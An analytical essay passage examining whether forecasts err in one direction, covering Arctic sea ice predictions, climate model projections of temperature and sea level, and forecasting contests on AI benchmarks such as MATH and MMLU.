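While the standard models underestimated how fast the ice would shrink, a few scientists predicted that the summer ice would disappear within years. The two best known were Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and Peter Wadhams of Cambridge University.

Maslowski thought that sea ice extent was misleading because it ignores thickness. *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues, 2012) described a detailed regional model that reconstructs past ice from recorded weather. In that model, September ice thinned by about 44% between 1979 and 2002, while its extent fell by only about 16%. If the ice is thinning everywhere, a large area could vanish quickly once it becomes thin enough to melt in one summer.

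That argument is reasonable, but Maslowski made the forecast by extending a straight-line trend in ice volume to zero, not by running the model into the future. In their 2012 paper, he and his colleagues put the volume in late 2007 at under 9,000 km³, which implies a loss of roughly 1,000 km³ a year, since they estimated that the ice would last nine more years, until 2016, give or take three years. In the same passage, which Nafeez Ahmed (2013) quoted in a Guardian blog post, they acknowledged high uncertainty and called the estimate a lower bound on the time remaining.

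Maslowski had presented the forecast at a conference in December 2007, and it reached a large audience without those caveats. Al Gore cited it in his Nobel Peace Prize speech that month, saying that the summer ice could be gone in as little as seven years. He also mentioned another study's estimate of up to 22 years.

Wadhams used another reconstruction, the University of Washington's PIOMAS, which combines a model of ice and ocean with observations. Schmidt, in *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!* (2025), recalls that Wadhams fitted the PIOMAS figures with an exponential curve that showed the loss accelerating and the ice running out by 2015. At a Royal Society meeting in 2014, Schmidt asked whether the curve had any physical basis and was told it did not. Wadhams still expected an ice-free summer the following year.

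In June 2015, Wadhams submitted a forecast of 0.98 million km² for that September's sea ice extent. The actual extent was 4.6 million km², according to the climate scientist Ed Hawkins on his blog Climate Lab Book (2016). By then Wadhams was telling a newspaper that the central Arctic would be free of ice in 2017 or 2018.

In April 2012, Schweiger, Lindsay and Bitz, three of the scientists who worked with PIOMAS, had already explained on RealClimate why this method was likely to fail. They accepted that the ice was in steep decline, since their own figures showed that September volume had fallen by 75% since 1979, but they objected to the choice of curve. Straight lines and exponentials keep falling until they reach zero, whereas climate models suggest that the loss should slow as the ice thins. Thin ice lets heat escape more easily from the water below, so it regrows faster in winter. Onshore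 winds also pile up thick ice north of Greenland, where it lasts unusually long.

Schweiger and colleagues also objected that fitting a curve cannot separate a forced trend from a fluctuation that lasts for decades. They took several runs of one climate model, all with the same greenhouse gases, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the years 1979–2011 in each. The extended curves diverged widely, although the forced trend was the same in every run. A forecaster with data from only one run would have confidently extended a trend that was partly due to chance.

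Schmidt points out that the methods behind these forecasts gave very different dates for zero ice when applied to extent or area instead of volume. Ice volume and extent have to reach zero together, so at least one of the curves had to be wrong.

By 2013, published estimates of when the Arctic would be nearly ice free in summer depended heavily on the method. Overland and Wang (2013), in *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?*, compared three methods. Extrapolating sea ice volume gave 2020 or earlier, assuming several more sudden losses like those of 2007 and 2012 gave 2030 plus or minus ten years, and climate models gave 2040 or later. The first estimate was wrong, and it is too early to choose between the other two.

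### What the ice has done since

September sea ice extent has not fallen below its 2012 record low. *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years* (England, Polvani and colleagues, 2025) found no statistically significant decline in September ice between 2005 and 2024. The extent fell by 0.29 or 0.35 million km² a decade, depending on the satellite dataset. That is four to five times slower than in 1993–2012, the 20-year period of fastest decline on record. The slowdown appeared in every month of the year, and the estimated volume of ice also fell little after about 2010.

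A trend that is not statistically significant may still be real. A decline of this size could come from ordinary year-to-year variation alone or from a slow underlying decline.

England and his colleagues then checked how often models simulate such a pause. For every CMIP5 and CMIP6 model with at least ten runs, they counted the runs that lost less ice over the same 20 years than the satellites recorded. The share averaged nearly 20% and ranged from zero to about 40% between models. The two models that never produced a pause both warm very strongly in response to greenhouse gases. The pause is evidence that some models lose ice too fast, whereas the observations available in 2007 had indicated that models lost it too slowly.

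The 20% figure applies to one period, which the researchers chose because they had already seen the pause. The chance of a similar pause at some time in a longer record would be higher, which supports their view that pauses are a normal part of the decline.

The forced loss for 2005–2024 was larger than the observed loss in more than 85% of the model and scenario combinations that England and colleagues examined. They conclude that internal variability has probably been masking a continuing forced decline, and that it probably sped up the loss before that. Roughly half the models showed a slowdown in the forced decline itself. Among runs with a pause, the pause lasted another five years in almost half and another ten in a quarter. Afterward, the ice tended to shrink about 0.6 million km² a decade faster than the long-term trend.

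Geography may also explain the slowdown. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, notes that most of the ice farther south now melts by early September. The surviving ice is mostly north of 76°N, where the season of strong sunshine is short. Climate.us' *Arctic sea ice 2026 summer minimum extent tied for 10th lowest* (2026) likewise lists the earlier loss of thick, old ice as a major suspected cause of the flattening, and natural variability as a possible contributor. This resembles the slowing that Schweiger and colleagues had expected in 2012. The two explanations can both be partly right. If a temporary fluctuation is hiding the loss, the ice should decline rapidly when the fluctuation reverses, whereas the decline may stay slow for longer if the remaining ice is simply harder to melt.

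The winter part of the pause has ended. Chan, Silvano and Josey (2026), in *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline*, added the two latest winters to the record. Average February–March extent fell by 0.93 million km², or 5.8%, between 2024 and 2025, the largest year-to-year drop in the satellite record. It rose by 0.30 million km² in 2026 but was still the second lowest on record, while November–January extent reached a new low. Including these years makes the 20-year winter trends statistically significant again.

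The 2025 drop for February and March fell outside the range that contains 95% of comparable CMIP6 changes, though some runs had drops as large. In the 13 simulated cases most like it, the ice recovered a little the next year but did not return to its earlier level, as also happened in 2026. The speed of the reversal shows how much a 20-year trend depends on its last few years. Treating the September pause as permanent would be as unwise as extending the steep decline of the 2000s was.

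September ice extent has not declined along with winter extent. The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) reports in *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) that the ice reached its 2026 minimum of 4.60 million km² on 12 September, tying with 2008, 2010 and 2025 for tenth lowest. Global air temperatures were at or near record highs from June to August, but NSIDC's *"Stranger Things" in the 2026 Arctic* (2026) describes the summer over the Arctic Ocean as cool and stormy. Local weather like this can strongly affect the ice in a single year.

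Thoman finds no significant trend in the annual minimum since 2007. In 15 of those 20 years it lay between 4.1 and 4.8 million km². But those 20 minimums are the lowest in the satellite record, and the 2026 minimum was nearly 15% below the lowest minimum before 2007. Summer ice in the seas north of Siberia has recovered slightly over the past six years, ice north of Alaska has stayed about level for 15 years, and ice on the Atlantic side has kept shrinking.

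### Model error, variability or caution?

The later record allows a very rough split of the original miss between model error and internal variability. England (2025), in *Why the recent slowdown in Arctic sea ice loss is only temporary*, reports research that attributes up to two-thirds of the decline through 2012 to human-caused warming. If the same share applies to the observed decline of 9.1% a decade for 1979–2006, human-caused warming accounts for at most 6.1% a decade. The CMIP3 models averaged 4.3%, which is 4.8 points below the observed rate. The models' underestimate of the human-caused decline would then explain at most 1.8 points of that gap, or a little over a third, and internal variability would explain the rest.

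Model error explains more of the gap between observed and projected ice loss over the longer record, because slower loss after 2007 has partly offset the faster loss before it. For 1979–2024, the observed loss was 11% a decade and the CMIP3 average was 4.5%, a gap of 6.5 points. If about 85% of the observed loss is forced, as in the CMIP6 models, the forced trend is about 9.3% a decade. Model error would then explain 4.8 of the 6.5 points, or nearly three-quarters.

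Both figures are imprecise. The first uses a two-thirds estimate from a slightly different period, and the second relies on models whose developers had already seen most of the observed ice loss. Still, the two calculations are compatible. Internal variability probably explains much of why the gap between models and observations looked so large in 2007, and model error explains most of why the gap persisted after the ice loss slowed. Even after nearly two decades of slow decline, the older models still simulated ice loss at less than half the observed rate.

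There is little sign that human caution contributed to the models' error. Coarse grids, simple ice physics and errors in the simulated ocean are enough to explain the weak response. Modellers might have rejected versions that lost ice alarmingly fast, but choosing versions that reproduced past ice realistically would have had a similar effect, because the record showed no collapse until the mid-2000s. Scientists also discussed the mismatch openly. Stroeve and colleagues put "faster than forecast" in the title of a paper they submitted in February 2007, before that September's record low.

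Caution is easier to suspect in how people used the projections. According to a notice about Overland and Wang's study from ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium, scientists had been conservative, with a bias toward late dates. Hawkins notes that the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report of 2013 projected when the Arctic would be "reliably" ice-free, meaning more than five Septembers in a row with less than 1 million km² of sea ice. It gave no date for the first such September, which would come sooner, so a reader could easily mistake the projected date for the first one. But there was a good scientific reason for the choice. Hawkins cites work by Alexandra Jahn and colleagues which found that internal variability alone spreads the date of the first ice-free summer over about 20 years.

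Most experts were also right to reject the forecasts of Maslowski and Wadhams, even though the standard models were clearly underestimating ice loss at the time. As Schmidt has argued, the experts objected to the method behind the forecasts, not to how dramatic they were.

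## Do climate projections mostly err in one direction?

To measure how often climate projections come out too low, researchers have to collect every projection that meets a fixed rule and count how many were too low and how many too high. Memorable surprises such as Arctic sea ice can't show how often this happens, because they leave out the projections nobody remembers. Researchers have done such counts for global temperature and, less completely, for sea level and other parts of the climate.

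### Global temperature

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched for model projections published before the early 1990s that gave both future temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. They found 14, the oldest from 1970, and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports. They compared each projection with the warming measured from its publication to 2017, or to its final year if that came sooner.

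Ten of the 17 projections matched the measured trends within the uncertainty. Four projected too much warming and three projected too little. Three of those seven misses come from one 1988 model, which Hansen's team ran with high, middle and low emissions.

A temperature projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other outside influences cause, in watts per square metre (W/m²). They divided the warming in each projection by the rise in human-caused forcing and did the same for the real world. They then scaled both to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 W/m²:

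warming per doubling = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

Suppose a model projects 0.6 °C of warming from a forcing of 1.2 W/m². Doubling CO₂ adds about 3.7 W/m² of forcing, so this is equivalent to 3.7 × 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 1.85 °C per doubling. If forcing then rises by only 0.8 W/m² and the world warms by 0.4 °C, the projected warming was 50% too high. The observed warming is also equivalent to 1.85 °C per doubling, so the projection was too high because the modeller overestimated emissions, even though the model's response to forcing was accurate.

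On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations, two showed too strong a response and one showed too weak a response. One of the two strong responses is probably an artefact of the method. In the low-emissions run of the 1988 model, forcing stays roughly constant after 2000 while delayed warming from earlier emissions continues, which makes the ratio misleading.

Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, which his team thought the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%. Its forcing rose 27% faster than the best estimate of the real forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21% that the forcing error doesn't explain. Part of this excess arises because model trends use air temperature everywhere, while observations use water temperature at sea, which makes the model trends about 7% too high for the comparison. The rest is within the uncertainty. The forcing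 in the IPCC's 1990 projection also rose too fast, by 55%, which supports Rahmstorf's objection to Pielke's comparison.

Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. But agreement within the uncertainty is a lenient standard for the newer projections. The projections averaged 0.69 on a skill score where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change, but the uncertainty range for the IPCC's 2001 projection ran from 0.15 to 0.98. Several models from the 1970s also had errors that offset each other. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly, and counted only carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak.

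Projections that each pass the test could still mostly err in one direction. *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), by Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, describes the results. One reader objected there that over two-thirds of the projections had been too warm. If so, this is the opposite of what the least-drama hypothesis predicts, and the 7% mismatch in measurement would account for part of the warm bias.

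Some of the newer CMIP6 models warm too much. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, note that the climate sensitivity of some models is probably too high. For its 2021 report, the IPCC adjusted the CMIP6 projections using observed warming and other evidence about sensitivity, rather than simply averaging the models. This lowered the upper end of the range. The IPCC had good evidence for the adjustment, so the lower figures are not in themselves a sign of conservative bias.

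### Has warming accelerated?

Hansen thinks the good temperature record hides two errors. Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated*, argue that the IPCC's best estimate understates both the cooling effect of aerosols and the climate's sensitivity. These errors would cancel for as long as the air stayed polluted. To see how, assume that greenhouse gases add 4 W/m² of forcing and that warming is proportional to what remains after subtracting the aerosol cooling:

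| | Aerosol cooling | Warming per W/m² | Warming in polluted air | Warming in clean air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak aerosols, low sensitivity | 1 W/m² | 0.4 °C | 1.2 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Strong aerosols, high sensitivity | 2 W/m² | 0.6 °C | 1.2 °C | 2.4 °C |

Both versions match past warming equally well, but once countries clean up their air, the second gives 0.8 °C more.

Hausfather and colleagues' correction for emissions doesn't rule this out. It depends on an estimate of the real forcing, which, as Schmidt acknowledges, is uncertain mainly because of aerosols. If aerosols cooled the planet more than researchers think, the real forcing was smaller and the climate is more sensitive. Some of the models that passed would then respond too weakly.

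Hansen's evidence is a jump of more than 0.4 °C in global temperature within two years. The 12-month average peaked in August 2024 at 1.6 °C above the 1880–1920 level. He and his colleagues attribute about half the jump to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and most of the rest to a 2020 rule that cut aerosol pollution from ships. Satellites show the Earth reflecting less sunlight, most clearly over the North Pacific and North Atlantic, where ships are the main source of aerosols. Hansen's team also predicted that the temperature would not fall much below 1.5 °C over the next few years, even after El Niño ended, which others can use to check the explanation. In a short reply, Climate Uncensored's *Has Global Warming Accelerated* observes that scientists with the same robust data often reach different conclusions because they start from different assumptions.

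Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf looked for acceleration by estimating the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun, and subtracting them from five temperature records. The adjusted temperature rose by about 0.2 °C a decade from the 1970s and by about 0.35 °C a decade from around 2015, according to the American Geophysical Union's press release, *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade* (2026). Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, points out that Foster and Rahmstorf found no acceleration in a similar study in 2011, so their method doesn't automatically show acceleration.

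Other researchers are less sure. The statistician Robert Lund told Live Science that there was no statistical evidence of a faster rate, and Hausfather was also cautious. The campaign group Scientist Rebellion, in *Global warming is accelerating*, cites a separate estimate of 0.27 °C a decade for 2015–2024. Part of the difficulty is that ten years is a short time, and Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* treats 15 years as the shortest period over which a trend is worth examining. Subtracting the effect of El Niño makes a shorter period usable, but only if that effect is estimated accurately. According to another Skeptical Science post, the evidence for acceleration includes climate models, ocean heat and the Earth's energy imbalance as well as surface temperatures.

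Even if warming has accelerated, that alone doesn't make the projections too low, because the scenarios in the IPCC's 2021 report already included some acceleration. Rahmstorf says the observed rate is still within the models' range, but he calls such a large increase "a bit unexpected" and thinks models may not allow enough for cleaner air. If the new rate lasts, a future version of Hausfather's comparison could well find that recent projections were too low, for much the reason Hansen gives.

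### Sea level

In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and their colleagues checked the sea-level projections in the IPCC's 1996 report against satellite measurements, which now span more than 30 years. The report's most likely figure was a rise of almost 8 cm in 30 years, and the sea rose 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*.

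The 1996 report's projection of total sea-level rise was close partly because its errors cancelled. It underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. Scientists then knew little about how warm seawater can destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has since flowed into the ocean faster than they foresaw. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the report must have overestimated the other contributions, such as the expansion of warming seawater, by a combined total of roughly 1 cm.

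These errors may not keep cancelling out. The rate of sea-level rise doubled over the 30 years. A collapse of part of the Antarctic ice sheet, which is unlikely but possible this century under current projections, would raise sea level by far more than any plausible error in the projected expansion of seawater. An assessment can therefore project total sea level accurately for decades and still be a poor guide to the risk from ice.

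The IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections were, if anything, slightly high for 2007–2022. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo et al., 2026) compares them with satellite measurements. The projected global rise was 4.0 mm a year and the measured rise was 3.74 mm. Three statistical methods for filtering out internal variability gave observed rates between 3.5 and 4.1 mm, so the direction of this small error depends on the method. The projections were too high in some regions and too low in others.

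Camargo and colleagues also compared the components of sea level rise with projections, but this comparison is less reliable than the comparison of totals. They found that water added to the ocean, mostly by melting land ice, raised the sea by 1.81 mm a year, and that changes in the ocean's density and circulation, the other main component, raised it by 0.70 mm. Together these make 2.5 mm, far short of the 3.74 mm that satellites measured, so at least one of them is probably too low. The projected figure for added water was 2.29 mm a year. If the observed 1.81 mm is right, the IPCC went from underestimating the contribution of ice to overestimating it.

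The IPCC's projections of sea-level rise were too high in 1990, slightly too low in 1996, well below the observed rate in 2001 and about right in 2013. The 2007 range left out faster ice flow. The middle reports fit the least-drama hypothesis, but the comparisons are far from independent because they cover overlapping years of the same sea-level record.

### Antarctic sea ice and other trends

Climate models simulate a decline in Antarctic sea ice since 1979, but the ice expanded slightly for decades and then contracted suddenly from 2016. Until then, models had overpredicted sea ice loss in the Antarctic while underpredicting it in the Arctic. The same models simulate both poles, and a preference among modellers for undramatic results would not explain why they overpredicted the Antarctic loss.

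The sudden loss of Antarctic sea ice doesn't show that the models were right, because they simulated a steady decline, while the ice grew for decades and then collapsed. The models also simulate warming at the surface of the Southern Ocean, where observers have found slight cooling. Still, the models seem to exaggerate ice loss much more in a comparison that ends in 2015 than in one that includes the later loss.

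Simpson and colleagues surveyed published comparisons between models and observations for 27 features of the climate. They looked mainly at simulations that used the actual history of greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences, so the survey tests the models' physics more than anyone's ability to forecast. They rated ten features as successes, including the rise in global temperature, the increase in atmospheric moisture and the growing number of marine heatwaves. Seven were partial successes, in which most models had the direction right but the size wrong or doubtful. Six were discrepancies, and four were too uncertain to judge.

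The 13 partial successes and discrepancies don't all point the same way:

- Models show too little change in about six cases. The Earth's energy imbalance has grown faster than they simulate, the contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics has increased more, and summers in western and central Europe have warmed more. The other three are the strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic, the increase in stationary summer weather patterns over Greenland, and, less certainly, how much faster the Arctic is warming than the rest of the world.
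- They show too much change in about four. The upper air of the tropics has warmed less than most models simulate, and tropical air circulation has weakened less. Rainfall may have become less variable than in the models, and the air in dry regions has not become moister as they simulate.
- In the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, the models have the direction wrong.
- For Arctic sea ice, internal variability makes the size of any remaining error hard to judge.

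If each of the ten errors in magnitude were equally likely to be an overestimate or an underestimate, at least six would be underestimates about 38% of the time, so finding six is no evidence of bias.

The errors are also connected. Most models simulate more warming in the eastern tropical Pacific than in the west, but the west has warmed more. Of 495 simulations, only one had a trend as large as the average estimate from the observational dataset Simpson and colleagues used. This error probably contributes to several others on the list, including those in the tropical circulation and the energy imbalance, so well under 13 of the errors are independent.

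Counting how often models overestimate or underestimate changes is also only a rough guide to whether their projections are too alarming or not alarming enough. Models that simulate moister air over dry regions have overestimated the change in humidity, but the drier reality is more worrying because dry air raises the risk of drought and fire. In the American Midwest, the hottest days have warmed less than models simulated, so the models gave the more alarming result there.

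Simpson and colleagues suspect that discrepancies between models and observations are easier to publish than successes, and warn that researchers who check enough regions and variables will find some mismatches by chance. Several reported discrepancies have disappeared on closer inspection. Early studies found the tropics widening much faster than in models, but better data and accounting for internal variability removed most of the gap. Models also seemed to miss an increase in extreme winter cold, but the apparent increase came from changes in where data were available. Schmidt thinks it may be premature to infer from any one discrepancy that something is fundamentally wrong, given how the Arctic sea ice models improved.

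### Does cautious language mean a cautious estimate?

Some researchers have looked for conservatism in the IPCC's choice of topics and wording instead of checking its numbers. IPCC authors grade many of their findings on two scales. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high and reflects how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. "Likelihood" is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%.

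*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez et al., 2019) counted the confidence and likelihood terms in the physical-science volume of the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. The average confidence was medium, and the average likelihood was "likely" or, for things the IPCC authors doubted, "unlikely". The paper called this tone remarkably conservative and attributed it to the IPCC's guidance, the complexity of the research and the IPCC authors' exposure to political disputes.

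The count describes the tone well, but it can't show that the estimates were too low. The average also depends on which findings the authors choose to grade, and a report that concentrates on open questions should have many medium-confidence findings. To show that the language was too cautious, one would have to find that the graded statements came true more often than their wording implied. Even that would be difficult, because "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so the label would be consistent with every "likely" statement coming true.

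*Betting on the best case* (Jehn et al., 2021) counted mentions of different levels of warming in IPCC reports and compared the counts with how probable each level was. The reports mentioned 1.5 °C and 2 °C far more often than their probability justified, and gave 3 °C and above much less attention than it warranted.

Governments had set 1.5 °C and 2 °C as their targets in the Paris Agreement, which gave researchers a good reason to study those levels, unrelated to avoiding alarm. The imbalance still leaves readers with less information about the damage that high warming would do, though it doesn't lower any temperature projection. In that respect it is more like the omission of ice flow in 2007 than a central estimate that was too low.

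### Public predictions of catastrophe

Individual public predictions have a very different record. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. The dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020 without the predicted catastrophe, the university reported in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). The average time to disaster was 22 years in predictions made before 2000 and 21 years in later ones.

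About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists acknowledged uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, compared with less than half for non-scientists. But predictions that left out uncertainty had more search results online. The public is therefore most likely to see the least careful forecasts, and someone who judged climate science by them would conclude that its claims are exaggerated.

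This count is a poor measure of accuracy, even for alarming forecasts. Rode notes that an apocalyptic prediction can only be observed to fail, since nobody would be compiling statistics after one came true. The predictions also often concern the collapse of societies or ecosystems, which depends on how people adapt as well as on the climate. Fischbeck considers much of the underlying science solid and thinks the problem lies in predicting the consequences of climate events. So the count doesn't offset the assessments' errors on sea level or ice.

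### The record by quantity

| Quantity | Projection or simulation compared with observations | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, projections from 1970 to 2001 | 10 of 17 agreed, 4 too warm, 3 too cool | No clear lean |
| Total sea level | 1990 too high, 1996 and 2001 too low, 2013 about right | Mixed |
| Ice sheets' share of sea-level rise, 1996 report | More than 2 cm too low over 30 years | Too little change |
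| Arctic September sea ice, CMIP3 models | Less than half the observed rate of loss | Too little change |
| Antarctic sea ice until 2015 | Simulated loss, observed slight growth | Wrong direction, too alarming |
| Tropical upper-air temperature | Most simulations warmed too much | Too much change |
| Summer warming in western and central Europe | Most simulations warmed too little | Too little change |
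| Tropical Pacific temperature pattern | Almost no simulation matched the observed trend | Wrong direction |

The table doesn't support the claim that climate projections are generally too low. Global temperature projections have the longest record and have been tested most systematically, and some were too high while others were too low. The clearest underpredictions involve ice, where models left out or simplified important processes. A general reluctance to alarm people should have lowered the temperature projections too. Brysse and colleagues could reply that global temperature was easier to calculate and so left less room for judgement, but their hypothesis would then apply only where the evidence was weak and a committee had to choose.

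## How far did forecasts made in 2021 to 2023 underpredict AI benchmarks?

The main test of AI benchmark forecasts from this period began in August 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt's research group commissioned a contest from the forecasting firm Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with more money for the later years. Hypermind pays by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters earn the most, on average, by stating the probabilities they believe, so participants had no financial reason to prefer a cautious answer.

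### Hypermind's forecasts for 2022

Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered two computer vision tests. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what people are doing in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures that an attacker has altered slightly to mislead the system, so it measures robustness more than general ability.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Place in the forecast distribution |
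|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Far upper tail |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Upper part, but plausible |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Lower part, but plausible |

According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was just under 52%, their median forecast for 2025. Their MMLU forecast was only about ten points too low, but their range was so narrow that they had given the actual score almost no chance.

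These forecasts looked bold when the contest closed. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50% on MATH. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do. MATH's creators had also observed that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Steinhardt therefore suspects that a typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than Hypermind's forecasters. This is plausible, but he found no forecasts that researchers had registered in advance to check it against.

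Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions, which may have made the misses look worse than they were. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% range for MMLU would have included the result without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

A separate forecast supports him on MATH. Steinhardt had paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH record in 2026, using software that allowed any distribution. The group put the chance of a score above 50.3% at only about one in four, and the record reached that level four years early. The website's limit can explain some of the underprediction on MMLU but very little of it on MATH.

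The contest's longer-range forecasts were also too low. Hypermind's forecasters gave a median of 52% on MATH for mid-2025, with a range of about 40% to 60%. Barnett's Metaculus question *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021) resolved at 94.8%, the record as of 1 January 2025, so the record was already more than 42 points above their median six months before the forecast date.

### The second year

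In July 2022 Steinhardt registered forecasts of his own for June 2023, after an hour's discussion with his research group. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* sets out how he reached them. For MATH he began with the trend. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and another year at that speed would have taken it to 85%. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big early jump, so he assumed 60% of the old speed:

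50.3 + 0.6 × 12 × 2.9 ≈ 71%

He also listed the improvements developers could still make, such as training on more mathematical text or choosing better among several attempted solutions. Adding up plausible gains gave 71% again. He gave a 12% chance that nobody would make much progress. Finally, he saw that the Metaculus crowd expected 74% and moved his median to 73%.

For MMLU, he started from the 74.2% that developers could reach by combining the strengths of two existing models. He estimated about 79% from further improvements he could foresee and about 85% from the past trend, and settled on 82%.

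| Forecaster, July 2022 | MATH median | MMLU median |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | Close to Steinhardt's |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MATH result at the 41st, so the MMLU result should have surprised him no more than the MATH result. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, because it was a little more optimistic overall and he had missed by more on MMLU.

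Hypermind's forecasters again gave the MMLU result almost no chance, although their MATH range included the outcome. Their median MMLU forecast in July was lower than the score that two existing models could have achieved together. Steinhardt had pointed this out publicly, and they had until mid-August to revise their forecasts. One participant thought that many of the others were poorly informed and that a chart of current scores on the website pulled their estimates down. The participant also wondered whether some people had never updated their forecasts from the year before, in which case part of the second miss was a repeat of the first.

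*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated in this experiment. They were the most accurate overall, but two questions are too few to judge calibration. Steinhardt says the same about his own record.

Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH was three points too high, but this also depended on a rule about training data. The OpenAI paper that set the record described a better way of choosing among the model's attempted solutions, which raised the score by about ten points, to about 80%. The rules excluded that result because the researchers had trained on forbidden data. If it had counted, his median would have been seven points too low.

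At longer range, even Metaculus forecast too little progress. In July 2022, its median forecast for the MATH record was 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. AI had already reached 94.8% by January 2025, almost seven points above the June 2025 forecast. Metaculus missed by much less than Hypermind, partly because its forecasters had seen Minerva's result and partly because a forecast of 88% can't be more than 12 points too low.

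### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was a broader test that had more participants and included questions outside AI. It ran from June to October 2022, so participants could revise their forecasts after Minerva's jump on MATH. At least one participant cited the failure of Hypermind's forecasters as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-stage tournament in which 169 participants made individual forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams, and each team wrote up its main arguments. For questions about outcomes too far in the future to check, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

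The discussion worked less well than the design suggests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds about the major risks. In the comments below it, one participant recalled that replies took more than a week, by which time the question was no longer fresh, and that most other people's notes were hastily written. A reader noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. AI specialists were also scarce. According to Hadshar's figures, nine forecast the date of advanced AI, and only five forecast whether a well-known philosopher would declare that human-level AI had arrived.

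By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Three of them concerned benchmark scores: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Another asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the average probability that each group had given to what happened:

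| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress on all four benchmarks. If the figures give the chance of a result at least as good as the actual one, the QuALITY result was close to the experts' median, and their MATH and MMLU forecasts were low, but not unusually so. The superforecasters did considerably worse, though the Olympiad result was the only one to which they had given less than a 5% chance. Hypermind's forecasters had missed by far more the year before.

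The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of green hydrogen, made by splitting water with renewable electricity, was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million tonnes.

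The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon removal. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI progress. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

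Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change method and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

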